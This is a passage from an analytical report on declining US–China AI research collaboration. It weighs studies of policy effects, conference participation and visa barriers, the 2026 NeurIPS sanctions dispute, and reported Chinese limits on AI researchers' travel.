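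Congress has considered going further. In 2025 John Moolenaar, the select committee's chairman, proposed the SAFE Research Act. The bill (Moolenaar, 2025, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*) would stop every federal research agency from funding a researcher who is affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity", or whose collaborators are. COSSA, an association of social science bodies, explained in *Research Community Responds to SAFE Research Act* that researchers would have to cut such ties for at least five years to become eligible again. The Asian American Scholar Forum warned that the bill did not clearly define "affiliation", which could lead to arbitrary and biased enforcement.

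The House passed the act as part of its defence bill for fiscal year 2026, but negotiators left it out of the final version in December 2025. They also dropped a proposed Senate ban on contracts between Pentagon-funded universities and certain foreign entities, and a House provision that would have barred leaders of defence research projects from working with such entities for three years, according to AIP. The limit tied to the Section 1286 list survived, but only for another year.

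Any new attempt could come through the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October 2026. Congress was also considering measures to revive the China Initiative in December 2025, according to *US-China tension fuels decoupling in tech research, study shows* (Kan and Meghjani).

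The fall in joint papers began around 2019, so the relevant policies are the China Initiative and the NIH investigations, along with the hostility that came with them. The rules of 2025 and 2026 came too late to have caused it, but they may reduce joint papers in the coming years.

### Comparing exposed and unexposed researchers

If American scientists with Chinese partners did worse after 2018, policy might be the reason, but so might the pandemic or anything else that happened in those years. Economists deal with this by finding a second group that lived through the same years without the same exposure to the policy. They then compare how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences:

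effect = (change in the exposed group) − (change in the unexposed group)

Jia and colleagues compared two groups of American life scientists. The exposed group was 35,140 scientists who had written at least one paper with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The unexposed group was 78,086 scientists who had foreign co-authors, but none in China.

| Average citations to a scientist's papers from one year | 2015–2018 | 2019–2021 | Change |
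|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists with partners in China | 383.8 | 147.4 | −62% |
| Scientists with foreign partners only elsewhere | 114.0 | 47.9 | −58% |

Citations fell sharply in both groups because newer papers have had less time to collect them, so the policy's effect has to be judged by comparing the two declines. Citations fell to 38.4% of their earlier level for scientists with Chinese partners and to 42.0% for the others, so having Chinese partners was associated with a further loss of about 9%. Looking only at scientists with Chinese partners would greatly exaggerate the policy's harm. Comparing the groups only after 2018 would make Chinese partners seem protective, because scientists who had them were better cited all along.

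After adjusting for other differences between the groups, Jia and colleagues estimated that citations to papers in PubMed, the main medical database, fell by 10.1%. The number of these papers fell by only 2.1%.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed at the same rate without the investigations. This cannot be proved, but the two groups followed similar trends before 2018, and the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic. The decline was also larger in fields that depended more on NIH money. In a field where the share of papers with NIH funding was 14 percentage points higher, the decline was about 2.7 points greater. The investigations would explain this pattern, but there is no obvious reason why the pandemic or a travel ban would produce it.

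This is good evidence that the NIH investigations hurt American life scientists, but it isn't direct evidence about AI researchers, who depend much less on the NIH. It also mainly measures how well scientists did, not how many joint papers they wrote.

Aghion and colleagues address the question more directly, because they estimated the effect on joint papers. They compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors with 17,858 who had relied on Europeans. Both groups worked under Chinese rules and had partners far away, so changes in Chinese incentives or a halt to travel should have affected them about equally. After 2018, the first group's papers with Americans fell by about 7% relative to the second group's papers with Europeans, and by about 14% in top journals.

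Most of the damage was to new partnerships. The probability that a researcher in the exposed group published with a new or short-term American co-author fell by 1.8 percentage points, from about 24.5%, while work with long-standing American partners became slightly more common. The researchers found replacement co-authors elsewhere, but these were less accomplished on average, and citations to the researchers' papers fell by 6%. If fewer partnerships begin, the number of joint papers should keep falling for years as existing partnerships end. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that a study with a similar design found a considerably smaller effect, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

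Flynn and colleagues used data that end in 2019, so the pandemic cannot explain their findings. From 129,223 public CVs, they found that from 2016 onwards, students with Chinese names became 3.5 percentage points (about 15%) less likely to choose an American doctoral programme, relative to other students. Those who did choose one were 4% less likely to take their first job in the United States. Researchers in China also began to cite American work less, compared with British work, while American citations of Chinese papers did not change on average.

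The decline in students began two years before the China Initiative. Flynn and colleagues attribute it mainly to a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful contact for fear of hostility or damage to their careers. Applications and enrolment fell more in Republican-leaning states, and the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell even among those with no professional ties to China. If they are right, the political climate did some of the harm before any formal rule existed, and ending a programme would not automatically undo that harm.

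*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 American scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 whose foreign partners were in other countries. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese partners received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the others. Many switched topics, as Gang Chen of MIT did when he moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics, and those who switched lost less funding. By the end of 2021, 92% of the group with Chinese partners were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others. The departures were concentrated in engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences.

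None of these four studies examines AI separately. Jia and colleagues cover only the life sciences, and the other three include computing as one field among many. Their results show that American policy and hostility can reduce contact, but the size of the effect in AI could be quite different.

### Growth inside China

Caroline Wagner of Ohio State University, who wrote *The Securitization of Science*, thinks policy did much less. If American policy had driven the fall in the share of China's papers with international co-authors, that share should have fallen most in the most sensitive fields, but it fell far less in engineering than in psychology.

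Wagner attributes the falling share of international papers in China's output to faster growth in research within China. Papers with only Chinese institutions rose from about 464,000 in 2018 to 1.08 million in 2025. Subtracting these from China's total output leaves about 140,000 international papers in 2018 and 230,000 in 2025, an increase of more than half.

This is a strong case against treating the falling share as proof that policy worked. The comparison between fields is weaker, because a field with a high share of international papers can lose more percentage points. Suppose half of a field's papers have a foreign co-author. If domestic papers double and international ones hold steady, the share falls 17 points, from 50% to 33%. In a field that starts at 15%, the same doubling lowers the share by only 7 points, to 8%.

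Wagner's measure also counts partners from every country. If a computer scientist in Nanjing replaces a partner in Ohio with one in Singapore, the international share of China's papers stays the same, but there is one fewer joint US–China paper. Detecting the effect of American policy requires comparing China's joint papers with the US to its joint papers with other countries.

That comparison favours policy. Growth at home should dilute the shares of American and European partners alike. But Aghion and colleagues found that the European share of co-authors on Chinese papers kept rising, while the American share rose until 2018 and then dropped sharply. The Springer Nature figures on all of science show something similar: partnerships without Americans accounted for less than one point of the fall in China's international share. (This is approximate, because the American share peaked a year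 before the total, and some partners from other countries may have replaced Americans.)

Another version of the domestic explanation could still account for this, if Chinese researchers had needed Americans in particular because American laboratories were the best, and stopped needing them as Chinese laboratories improved. This is plausible for AI, where Chinese papers have had more citations on average than American ones since around 2019, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). But gradual improvement doesn't easily explain a sudden turn in 2018. Foreign partners also remained useful. Wagner found that China's international papers were still cited well above the world average for their fields, while its domestic ones only reached that average around 2024 or 2025.

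Wagner also looked for signs that researchers had kept collaborating but described their work more cautiously. In samples of computer science abstracts, the word "jamming" became half as common after 2018 in papers with a Chinese address, while its use worldwide rose almost fivefold. But "drone" became seven times as common in the Chinese papers, which would be unexpected if authors were trying to avoid military associations. The samples also include papers with no American author, so American policy may have had little effect on the wording.

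Growth within China probably explains most of the fall in international work as a share of Chinese science, but policy and hostility probably better explain why Americans lost so much more of that work than Europeans did. Wagner's paper does not rule this out. As Wagner says, it cannot separate the effect of policy from other causes, and partnerships that fear prevented do not appear in the data.

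Growth and other long-term changes may deserve more weight in AI than in other fields. Gallo and colleagues found that joint AI papers had been falling further below the expected number since the 2000s, and a policy from 2018 can't have started that trend.

### The pandemic, Chinese incentives and writing tools

The pandemic probably made the fall worse, but it is unlikely to be the main reason that joint papers with Americans fell more than those with other partners. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) found that China's international papers dropped sharply in 2021, most of all with the United States, and concluded that politics had mattered more than the pandemic. Counts for the latest year are often incomplete, but missing records alone should not make the drop larger for American partners.

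China also changed the rewards for working with foreigners. In March 2020 its government stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals, according to Flynn and colleagues. The Quincy Institute notes that the five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 had a separate programme for international scientific cooperation and that the two plans since then have no separate section on it, though it adds that cooperation may still be important to the government. These changes could have reduced joint papers after 2020, but they also affected partnerships with Europeans, and they came too late to explain the declines that began in 2019 or earlier.

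Government policy may matter more from now on. In 2026 the China Association for Science and Technology, a powerful official body, decided not to count papers at that year's NeurIPS as achievements when it assesses scientists. It did so after a dispute over whether the conference would exclude institutions under US sanctions, and kept to the decision after the organisers apologised, The Wire China reported. Researchers in China now have less reason to write NeurIPS papers with anyone, including Americans.

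AI may explain part of the fall after 2022, since researchers who can use a chatbot to polish their English may have less need for a co-author in an English-speaking country. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch, 2026) studied 109,393 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*. Among papers led from countries where English is not the main language, the share with a co-author in an English-speaking country fell from 17.8% to 12.2%. But the study didn't measure who used AI tools, and the journal's mix of authors changed at the same time. The number of papers led from Asia rose by half between 2022 and 2025, while the number led from non-English-speaking Europe fell by about a quarter. If Asian teams have fewer partners in English-speaking countries, that shift alone would lower the overall share.

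### What researchers report

Surveys can reveal partnerships that fear prevented or ended, which publication data mostly miss. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed about 1,300 Chinese-origin faculty at American universities and found widespread fear and anxiety, which led people to consider leaving the country or to stop applying for federal grants. Some of the lost funding that Li, Ma and colleagues measured may therefore be grants that scientists never applied for. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (Wang, 2024) reports that computer scientists were the most likely to feel insecure and unwelcome.

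Wang also profiled 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at 108 American universities and found that about half had started since 2018. Wang takes this as a sign that many experienced professors have left. But the number of professors in the sample grew by around 10% a year, a rate that doubles a group in about seven years, so about half would be recent arrivals even if nobody had left.

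Aghion and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of 1,949 researchers at top American universities. Among those who had recently done research involving China, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration there earlier than planned. The most common reason, given by 61%, was that they wanted to keep their distance because of the China Initiative. If that 61% is a share of those who ended or suspended a collaboration, about one in ten researchers with recent projects involving China did so for this reason. People with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer, but this is the most direct evidence that the policy ended particular partnerships.

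AI researchers describe the same caution. Ren Mengye, who teaches computer science at New York University, told The Wire China of seeing "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. This can't be true of the field as a whole, since NeurIPS had 141 joint papers in 2025. Ren also said that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university, a concern that paper counts don't measure.

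An unnamed computer science professor at a leading public university said that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". The professor's research is public, but the professor is still very careful with colleagues in China for fear of unwanted scrutiny. The university now struggles to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. One professor's impression is thin evidence, but it is consistent with the CVs that Flynn and colleagues analysed. Enrolment in American doctoral programmes fell by 5.7 percentage points among Chinese students from the highest-ranked universities, compared with 3.5 among Chinese students overall.

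## Who is missing from AI conferences, and why?

Chinese institutions now account for more of the papers at leading AI conferences than American institutions do, but for fewer of the attendees, at least where organisers publish both figures. US visa rules keep some researchers away, though nobody has counted how many. The clearest recent case of visa refusals reducing a Chinese delegation happened in Germany. In March 2026, Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott of NeurIPS in a dispute over US sanctions, which gave researchers in China a new reason to avoid the conference.

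### Whose papers get in

Three counts of papers at NeurIPS 2025 all put China ahead of the United States, but they differ on the size of the lead and which institution came first.

For the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang used AI tools to classify more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors. They found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022 the figures had been 27% and 46%. (The earlier edition used a much smaller sample, so the size of the swing is less certain than its direction.)

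AI World, a project that maps AI research and industry, counts papers. For *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) took affiliations from OpenReview, the conference's submission website, and counted each institution once per paper. In *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) used the project's data and concluded that China had become the largest contributor and was growing the fastest.

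The third count, Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, lists 12,046 for China and 9,058 for the United States. These must be counts of authors' names, since the conference accepted only 5,290 papers, and a researcher with ten papers probably appears ten times.

| Source | What it counts | China and the US | Leading institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment | Where a sample of authors work | 41% and 34% | Peking University first |
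| Praas and colleagues | Each institution once per paper | China first | Tsinghua, Google, Peking University |
| Paper Copilot | Apparently every author listed on every paper | 12,046 and 9,058 | Tsinghua, Peking University, Google |

The ranking depends on the counting method. If a paper has seven authors at Tsinghua and one at Google, counting institutions gives each one point, while counting authors gives Tsinghua seven and Google one. Google's lower place in Paper Copilot's list may mean only that its researchers tend to write in smaller groups, or that only one or two of them tend to be on papers with many authors.

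China's lead at ICLR in April 2026 was larger. *‘Basically a Chinese racket’*, an article by Ling in the South China Morning Post, reported the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy's analysis of more than 5,000 accepted papers. Of the papers from the 50 institutions with the most, mainland Chinese institutions had about 44% and American ones about 32%. Tsinghua had 332 papers, roughly twice as many as Stanford, Carnegie Mellon or MIT. With Hong Kong's 7.7% included, China's share was more than half. These figures cover only the top 50 institutions, so a country whose research is spread over many smaller universities would have a larger share of all the papers.

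Affiliation is a poor guide to nationality. The Carnegie Endowment found that 57% of the NeurIPS authors had earned their first degree in China, so at least 16% had studied there and now worked elsewhere. Many of the Chinese researchers at a conference in California may already live in the state.

### Who is in the room

A paper can appear at a conference without any of its authors attending in person. ICML (2026) told authors that they did not have to attend in person to publish and that one virtual registration per paper was enough.

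Unlike most conferences, ICLR publishes a breakdown of its participants by country. Fact sheets are available for its meetings in Singapore (ICLR, 2025) and Rio de Janeiro (ICLR, 2026).

| | Singapore, 2025 | Rio de Janeiro, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 3,704 | 5,357 |
| Participants in person | 10,435 | 7,054 |
| Virtual participants | 604 | 2,900 |
| From the United States | 2,172 (20%) | 2,375 (24%) |
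| From China | 1,946 (18%) | 1,804 (18%) |

In Rio, mainland Chinese institutions had nearly 1.4 times as many papers as American ones in the top-50 count, yet China had only about three quarters as many participants as the United States. US visas can't explain that gap, because the meeting was in Brazil. Visas also can't explain why Americans outnumbered participants from China in Singapore, where Chinese citizens have not needed a visa for short visits since 2024. The cost of travel may be part of the reason. American companies also send recruiters and engineers who have no paper to present, and some Chinese researchers need their own government's permission to go abroad.

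The Rio figures may overstate in-person attendance from China, because they combine people who travelled with people who watched from home. In Singapore, only 604 people took part online, so even if all of them were in China, at least 1,342 participants from China attended in person. The same calculation gives no minimum for Rio, which had more virtual participants than participants from China.

A conference's location clearly affects attendance. When ICLR moved from Singapore to Rio, in-person attendance fell by a third even though the number of accepted papers rose by 45%. ICML's attendance rose from somewhat more than 8,000 in Vancouver to 20,456 in Seoul the next year (ICML 2026). Seoul is a short flight from China, but the fact sheet doesn't break attendance down by country, so it doesn't show how many of the extra visitors came from China.

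The one from NeurIPS (2025) doesn't either, although US visas should have mattered more in San Diego than at any of these other meetings. For the 2024 meeting in Vancouver, there is only a journalist's description. Jiang wrote in the South China Morning Post that Chinese researchers and companies made up a notable portion of the attendees.

The widest known gap between China's share of papers and its share of registrations was at the 2026 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Bremen. *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, by the Chinese technology site Leiphone, reports that China submitted over 4,000 papers, more than 60% of the total, and had 541 accepted. That was probably about 55% of accepted papers, since the article's other figures imply a total of roughly 990. China also had the most registrations, with 669, two more than Germany, the host country, but this was only 26%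 of the total.

The reporter saw even fewer than 669 in the hall. That impression is rough, since a face doesn't show where someone works. But Chinese researchers who live in Europe would have made the delegation look bigger than it was, so the real gap may have been wider. Bo An, a vice-chair of the programme committee, blamed visas above all. He said some officers at the consulate in Guangzhou had been very strict and had refused many people who wanted to attend, though no count of the refusals exists.

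### How US visas keep people away

The visa a Chinese researcher needs to enter the United States depends on the purpose of the trip. Students use F visas, visiting scholars mostly use J visas, and conference attendees normally use B-1 business visas.

President Trump signed Proclamation 10043 in May 2020. It bars Chinese citizens from entering the United States on F or J visas for graduate study or research if they have ever studied at, worked for or received funding from an institution that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, a policy of putting civilian technology to military use. Undergraduates and permanent residents are exempt. The US government hasn't published a list of these institutions, so some applicants can't tell in advance whether the rule covers them. The Carnegie Endowment cites the proclamation when it suggests that tighter visa rules are one reason more Chinese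 researchers now stay in China.

The proclamation doesn't cover B-1 visas, so it doesn't stop anyone from coming to a conference for a week. It affects conferences indirectly, because a student who would have spent five years at an American university and gone to NeurIPS every December spends those years in China instead.

Visa delays can also keep researchers away from conferences. Consular officers can send an application to Washington for a security check, and are more likely to do so if the applicant works on a sensitive technology. The check can take weeks or months, and an approval that comes too late for the conference is as bad as a refusal. This year, NeurIPS authors had until 30 September, 67 days before the opening in Sydney, to say which site they preferred. They could not be sure which country's visa they needed until the organisers had assigned the sites.

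An officer can also refuse a visitor visa outright. US law presumes that applicants intend to immigrate unless they show otherwise, and they cannot formally appeal a refusal. That presumption is hard for doctoral students to overcome, because they often have no permanent job, property or family of their own to return to.

American visa rules can also keep Chinese researchers who live in the United States from attending conferences abroad. Someone whose visa has expired can stay to finish a degree, but will usually need a new visa to return from a conference in Singapore or Sydney. The new application brings the same risk of a long check.

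In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave this group another reason to worry when he announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Chinese Communist Party or in critical fields. He did not define either category. Within weeks Trump said Chinese students would be welcome as part of a trade deal, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000.

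The US government did begin revoking the visas of students with ties to China's government, KrASIA reported that December, but there is no public count of how many Chinese students lost them. About 254,000 were still enrolled in 2025–26, so the proportion can't have been large. More people were frightened by the announcement than had to leave because of it. At NeurIPS in San Diego, a Chinese doctoral student at the University of Texas said that holders of O-1 visas, which are for people of extraordinary ability, should be safe, but was unsure what Trump would do.

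There is no visa refusal rate for AI researchers. The State Department publishes refusal rates for visitor visas by nationality, but does not separate out applicants who were going to a conference. Evidence about individual presenters is mostly anecdotal and often concerns countries other than China. Yasser Roudi of King's College London, who was born in Iran, told The Transmitter in *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* that he had never been to NeurIPS, partly because it is difficult to get a US visa.

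Conference organisers could fill much of this gap. ICML makes people register before they request an invitation letter for a visa application, so it could compare how many people from each country received letters with how many collected their badges. The comparison wouldn't separate visa refusals from changes of plan, but a much higher no-show rate for one country would be hard to explain by changed plans alone.

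### Several cities at once

Organisers have responded by holding one conference in several places. In 2025 NeurIPS announced a second official site in Mexico City, citing soaring attendance and the trouble some people had had getting visas when there was only one location (NeurIPS, 2025; repeated in webmobi's *NeurIPS Announces Second Physical Location in Mexico City*, 2025).

The second site had only 463 attendees, under 2% of everyone who came in person, and eight workshops, compared with 55 in San Diego. People could watch most of the main talks at either site, but NeurIPS did not let those registered at one into the other. Without figures by country, there is no way to tell how many of the 463 had failed to get into the United States and how many lived nearby.

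The 2026 conference goes much further, with a main site in Sydney from 6 to 12 December and satellites in Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December (NeurIPS, 2026). Sydney has 48 workshops, Paris 28 and Atlanta 26 (NeurIPS, 2026). Each paper is guaranteed a place for one presenter at one site. Authors state a preference, but when a site fills up, the organisers assign places by a partly random draw and allow no changes afterwards, according to the registration guide (NeurIPS, 2026). The draw takes "necessity" into account, which may help a presenter who can't enter one of the three countries.

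With three sites, more people should be able to reach at least one, but they can no longer run into anyone at the other two. Here is an invented example with 100 researchers from the United States and 100 from China.

| Invented example | Sydney | Atlanta | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the United States | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| From China | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Possible US–China pairs | 1,800 | 600 | 300 |

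In a single city, 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs could meet. Across three cities, 2,700 could, which is 73% fewer.

Nobody meets everyone at a conference, so the actual loss of contact is smaller. Suppose each American has ten conversations with people picked at random from these two groups at the same site. If everyone met in one city, half of those conversations, or 500, would be with someone from China. With attendees split across the three sites, the total would be about 360, a fall of 28%.

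In this example, a single American city would produce more US–China conversations than the three sites only if visas and other obstacles kept out fewer than about 44 of the 100 people from China. So whether splitting NeurIPS helps contact between the two countries depends partly on the refusal rate, which nobody has published.

When a conference is split between Atlanta, Sydney and Paris, people have good reasons for choosing different cities, but their choices separate US and Chinese researchers more than a random split would. Americans who choose Atlanta avoid a flight across the Pacific, and Chinese students in the United States can attend there without having to re-enter the country. Someone in Shanghai who doubts that a US visa will arrive in time will choose Sydney or Paris. Old friends can try to choose the same city, so the people who lose most are those who would have met by chance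 at a poster.

### The sanctions dispute of March 2026

US sanctions law is another problem, and moving the main meeting to Australia did not solve it. The foundation that runs NeurIPS is in California, so the law applies to it wherever the conference takes place.

On 23 March the foundation published its 2026 handbook. In it, the foundation said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned entities, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions. The Wire China reported that the tool returned dozens of Chinese entities, including big telecommunications firms and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

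In a statement on 25 March, the China Computer Federation, the main professional society for computer scientists in China, asked Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). Caixin reported that two researchers at Tencent had turned down senior roles at the conference.

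Some of the protest came from outside China. Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois, who had reviewed for NeurIPS every year since 2020, declined to review. Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore, who had no link to any listed institution, also declined and called the policy absurd.

On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the official umbrella body for scientific societies, stopped accepting applications for money to attend NeurIPS 2026. CAST's *Statement* (2026) redirected the funds to conferences in China and to international conferences that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars". CAST also withdrew some recognition from NeurIPS 2026 papers, though less than some reports suggested. The papers no longer count as representative achievements in applications for CAST's own projects, but CAST still accepts their academic influence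 if the relevant Chinese society has evaluated them.

NeurIPS reversed course later the same day, as Baptista reported for Reuters. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) explained the handbook had linked to a government tool covering a "significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference has to follow. It blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations.

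Press accounts disagreed about which list NeurIPS had meant. Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* identified it as the list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), people and organisations with whom Americans may do almost no business, and reported that it included about 873 Chinese entities. An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's article placed Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii on the same list.

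The apology settles most of this. The law required NeurIPS to exclude SDNs, but the link led to a tool that also covers others, including Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii. These companies are on a separate Treasury "Non-SDN" list, which restricts American investment in them. The correction made a difference to them only because they are not SDNs.

NeurIPS's current rule, on its *Institutional Eligibility* page, excludes SDNs and anyone whom NeurIPS reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one, but accepts submissions from institutions in the Non-SDN category. (The page wrongly places OFAC in the State Department.) Baptista reported that the conference had already been excluding SDNs before 2026, so the correction restored the old policy.

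The episode lasted four days, and a researcher at Huawei could still submit a paper in May as in other years. But AI researchers in China had now seen how easily an American foundation could shut them out. The Transmitter reported calls for the foundation to move out of US jurisdiction. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State, favoured holding conferences outside the United States, which would help with visas but would not free an American foundation from sanctions law.

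### The IEEE and Huawei in 2019

Something very similar had happened seven years earlier at the IEEE, also an American organization and the world's largest professional society for engineers. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies. The IEEE then told its journal editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers, since an unpublished manuscript might count as restricted technology. Huawei employees could still submit papers and attend conferences.

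Chinese scientists protested, and the China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with the IEEE's Communications Society. Within a week the IEEE had received clarification from the Commerce Department and lifted the restriction.

In both cases an American organisation applied a rule about business to scientific publishing, went further than the law required, and backed down within days of a Chinese boycott. This kind of mistake is likely because breaking sanctions law risks heavy penalties, while being too strict mainly harms authors in another country, until they find a way to put pressure on the organisation.

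The 2026 clause was more severe because it would have excluded papers, while the IEEE had excluded only reviewers. Chinese institutions also had more power by then. American institutions still dominated the leading AI conferences in 2019, but by 2026 NeurIPS could have lost about two fifths of its authors in a full Chinese boycott.

Asking the government first might have prevented both disputes. Asking has helped before. The Transmitter notes that in 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals get permission to edit papers from countries under US embargo, which let the IEEE keep reviewing work from Iran and Cuba. Roudi thinks NeurIPS should at least say whether it has asked OFAC for exemptions for sanctioned institutions.

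### Did the boycott keep anyone away?

CAST kept its position after the apology, and some researchers remained unsure what to do. A Chinese scientist who used to help oversee reviewing at NeurIPS as an area chair told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit. They feared that a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. This chilling effect is much like the one among American professors, except that the pressure comes from the Chinese government. The evidence for it is one anonymous account from April, a month before the deadline, when people could still change their minds.

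Submissions by country would best show who is missing from NeurIPS, but as of 5 December 2026, the day before the Sydney meeting opens, the conference has published no country figures for submissions, accepted papers or attendance. The break between NeurIPS and Chinese institutions is not complete, since the organising committee still includes people from Peking University and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group.

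ICLR met in Rio a month after the dispute. PulseAugur's *China leads AI conference paper submissions amid US tensions*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report, says Chinese researchers attended in large numbers and takes this as a sign that political tension has not deterred them much. But nobody had called for a boycott of ICLR, and it had chosen its papers before the dispute began.

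IJCAI offers a closer comparison. The China Computer Federation, whose rankings matter for promotions at Chinese universities, had downgraded the conference from its A list to its B list, but IJCAI still received more than 4,000 Chinese papers. Leiphone concludes that people overestimate the federation's influence on where researchers submit. That may be true, but the downgrade may have come too late to affect many of this year's papers, since IJCAI's deadline is usually in January. Publishing at a lower-ranked conference might also harm an author less than a reputation for disloyalty would.

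In the longer term, the dispute may strengthen conferences inside China. In the weeks after it, CAST and other national bodies asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make their events more competitive, according to a scientist involved in one of the conferences. If the effort succeeds, a researcher in Beijing could build a career without applying for a foreign visa, and American researchers who wanted to meet that person would have to travel to China.

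## What limits has China placed on its AI researchers' travel?

No published Chinese rule stops AI researchers as a group from going abroad. The rules that China has published are narrower and mainly target people and companies that break technology export controls. But according to reports citing anonymous sources, mostly in the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, officials were advising leading AI figures in early 2025 to stay out of the United States, and by May 2026 some people at private companies needed permission for any foreign trip.

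| Date | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | Officials reportedly told leading AI figures to avoid the United States | Anonymous report |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek's parent company reportedly held some employees' passports | Anonymous report |
| March 2026 | Authorities reportedly barred the head of the AI company Manus from leaving China | Press reports |
| April 2026 | A regulator prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus | Published decision |
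| 26 May 2026 | Top AI staff at private firms reportedly needed approval to travel | Anonymous report |
| 1 July 2026 | Rules on outbound investment, including sending technical staff abroad, took effect | Published law |
| Early September 2026 | China's internet regulator said ordinary travellers were not the target of the new border rules | Named statement |
| 15 September 2026 | The border rules took effect | Published law |
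| 28 September 2026 | Some relatives reportedly needed approval too | Anonymous report |
| 16 October 2026 | Ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies | Published draft |

The anonymously sourced reports have been widely covered, but most of the coverage retells the same few stories. Articles that only repeat Bloomberg's report add no evidence to it.

### From advice to permission

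The Wall Street Journal's story of 28 February 2025 cited people familiar with the matter. According to Timsina's (2025) summary for Reuters, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, the authorities feared that Chinese experts might reveal confidential information about the country's progress, or that the United States might have an executive detained and use that person as a bargaining chip. The Journal compared the second fear to the case of Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive whom Canada detained in 2018 at Washington's request.

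This was guidance, not a ban. Nover (2025) traced the warnings to officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. Executives in AI and other sensitive industries, such as robotics, could still visit the United States and its allies if a trip was absolutely necessary. They had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials on their return what they had done and whom they had met. Having to report back could reduce contact even when a trip goes ahead, since some people will avoid meetings they would have to describe to the authorities.

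The Journal gave two examples. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and the founder of another major AI start-up cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing. Only the second case is direct evidence that Beijing limited travel, because Liang could have had other reasons for declining.

In March 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of some research staff. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dates the start of the controls at DeepSeek to early 2026, perhaps because it is describing a later, stricter stage or has the year wrong. It also reports that top researchers at other private companies were now handing their passports to their employers.

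An employer can keep someone in China by holding their passport as effectively as border officers can by enforcing an exit ban, but the two are legally quite different. *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (Song and Guan, 2026) explains the difference as it applies to public officials, whose employers often keep their passports and approve their trips. Going abroad without that approval is generally an internal disciplinary matter. Border officers can stop someone only after a competent authority has formally imposed a restriction and notified them. If private AI companies work the same way, much of the control over their researchers' travel could leave no public record.

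By 2026 the reported limits went beyond advice. *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that government agencies had begun to require exit approval for people in advanced AI work whom they considered strategically important. People on a controlled list must get this approval before travelling abroad. The article cited anonymous sources and named Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies affected. The people affected included start-up founders, researchers and executives, but it was unclear whether officials chose them by seniority or by role (Nusca, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, 2026).

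Some accounts made the policy sound much broader. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* opens by stating that China now requires people who work in AI at private firms to get approval before leaving the country, which would cover a very large number of engineers. The article later reports that officials had assessed individuals by their impact on China's AI ambitions, not only by employer or position, and that some AI engineers previously had to report their travel plans but were still free to go.

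The reported change between 2025 and 2026 also suggests that officials worried more about leaks, or about people leaving for good, than about arrests. If arrests were the main worry, officials could have limited travel only to the United States and to countries that might hand someone over to it, rather than requiring approval for travel to any country.

### The older controls

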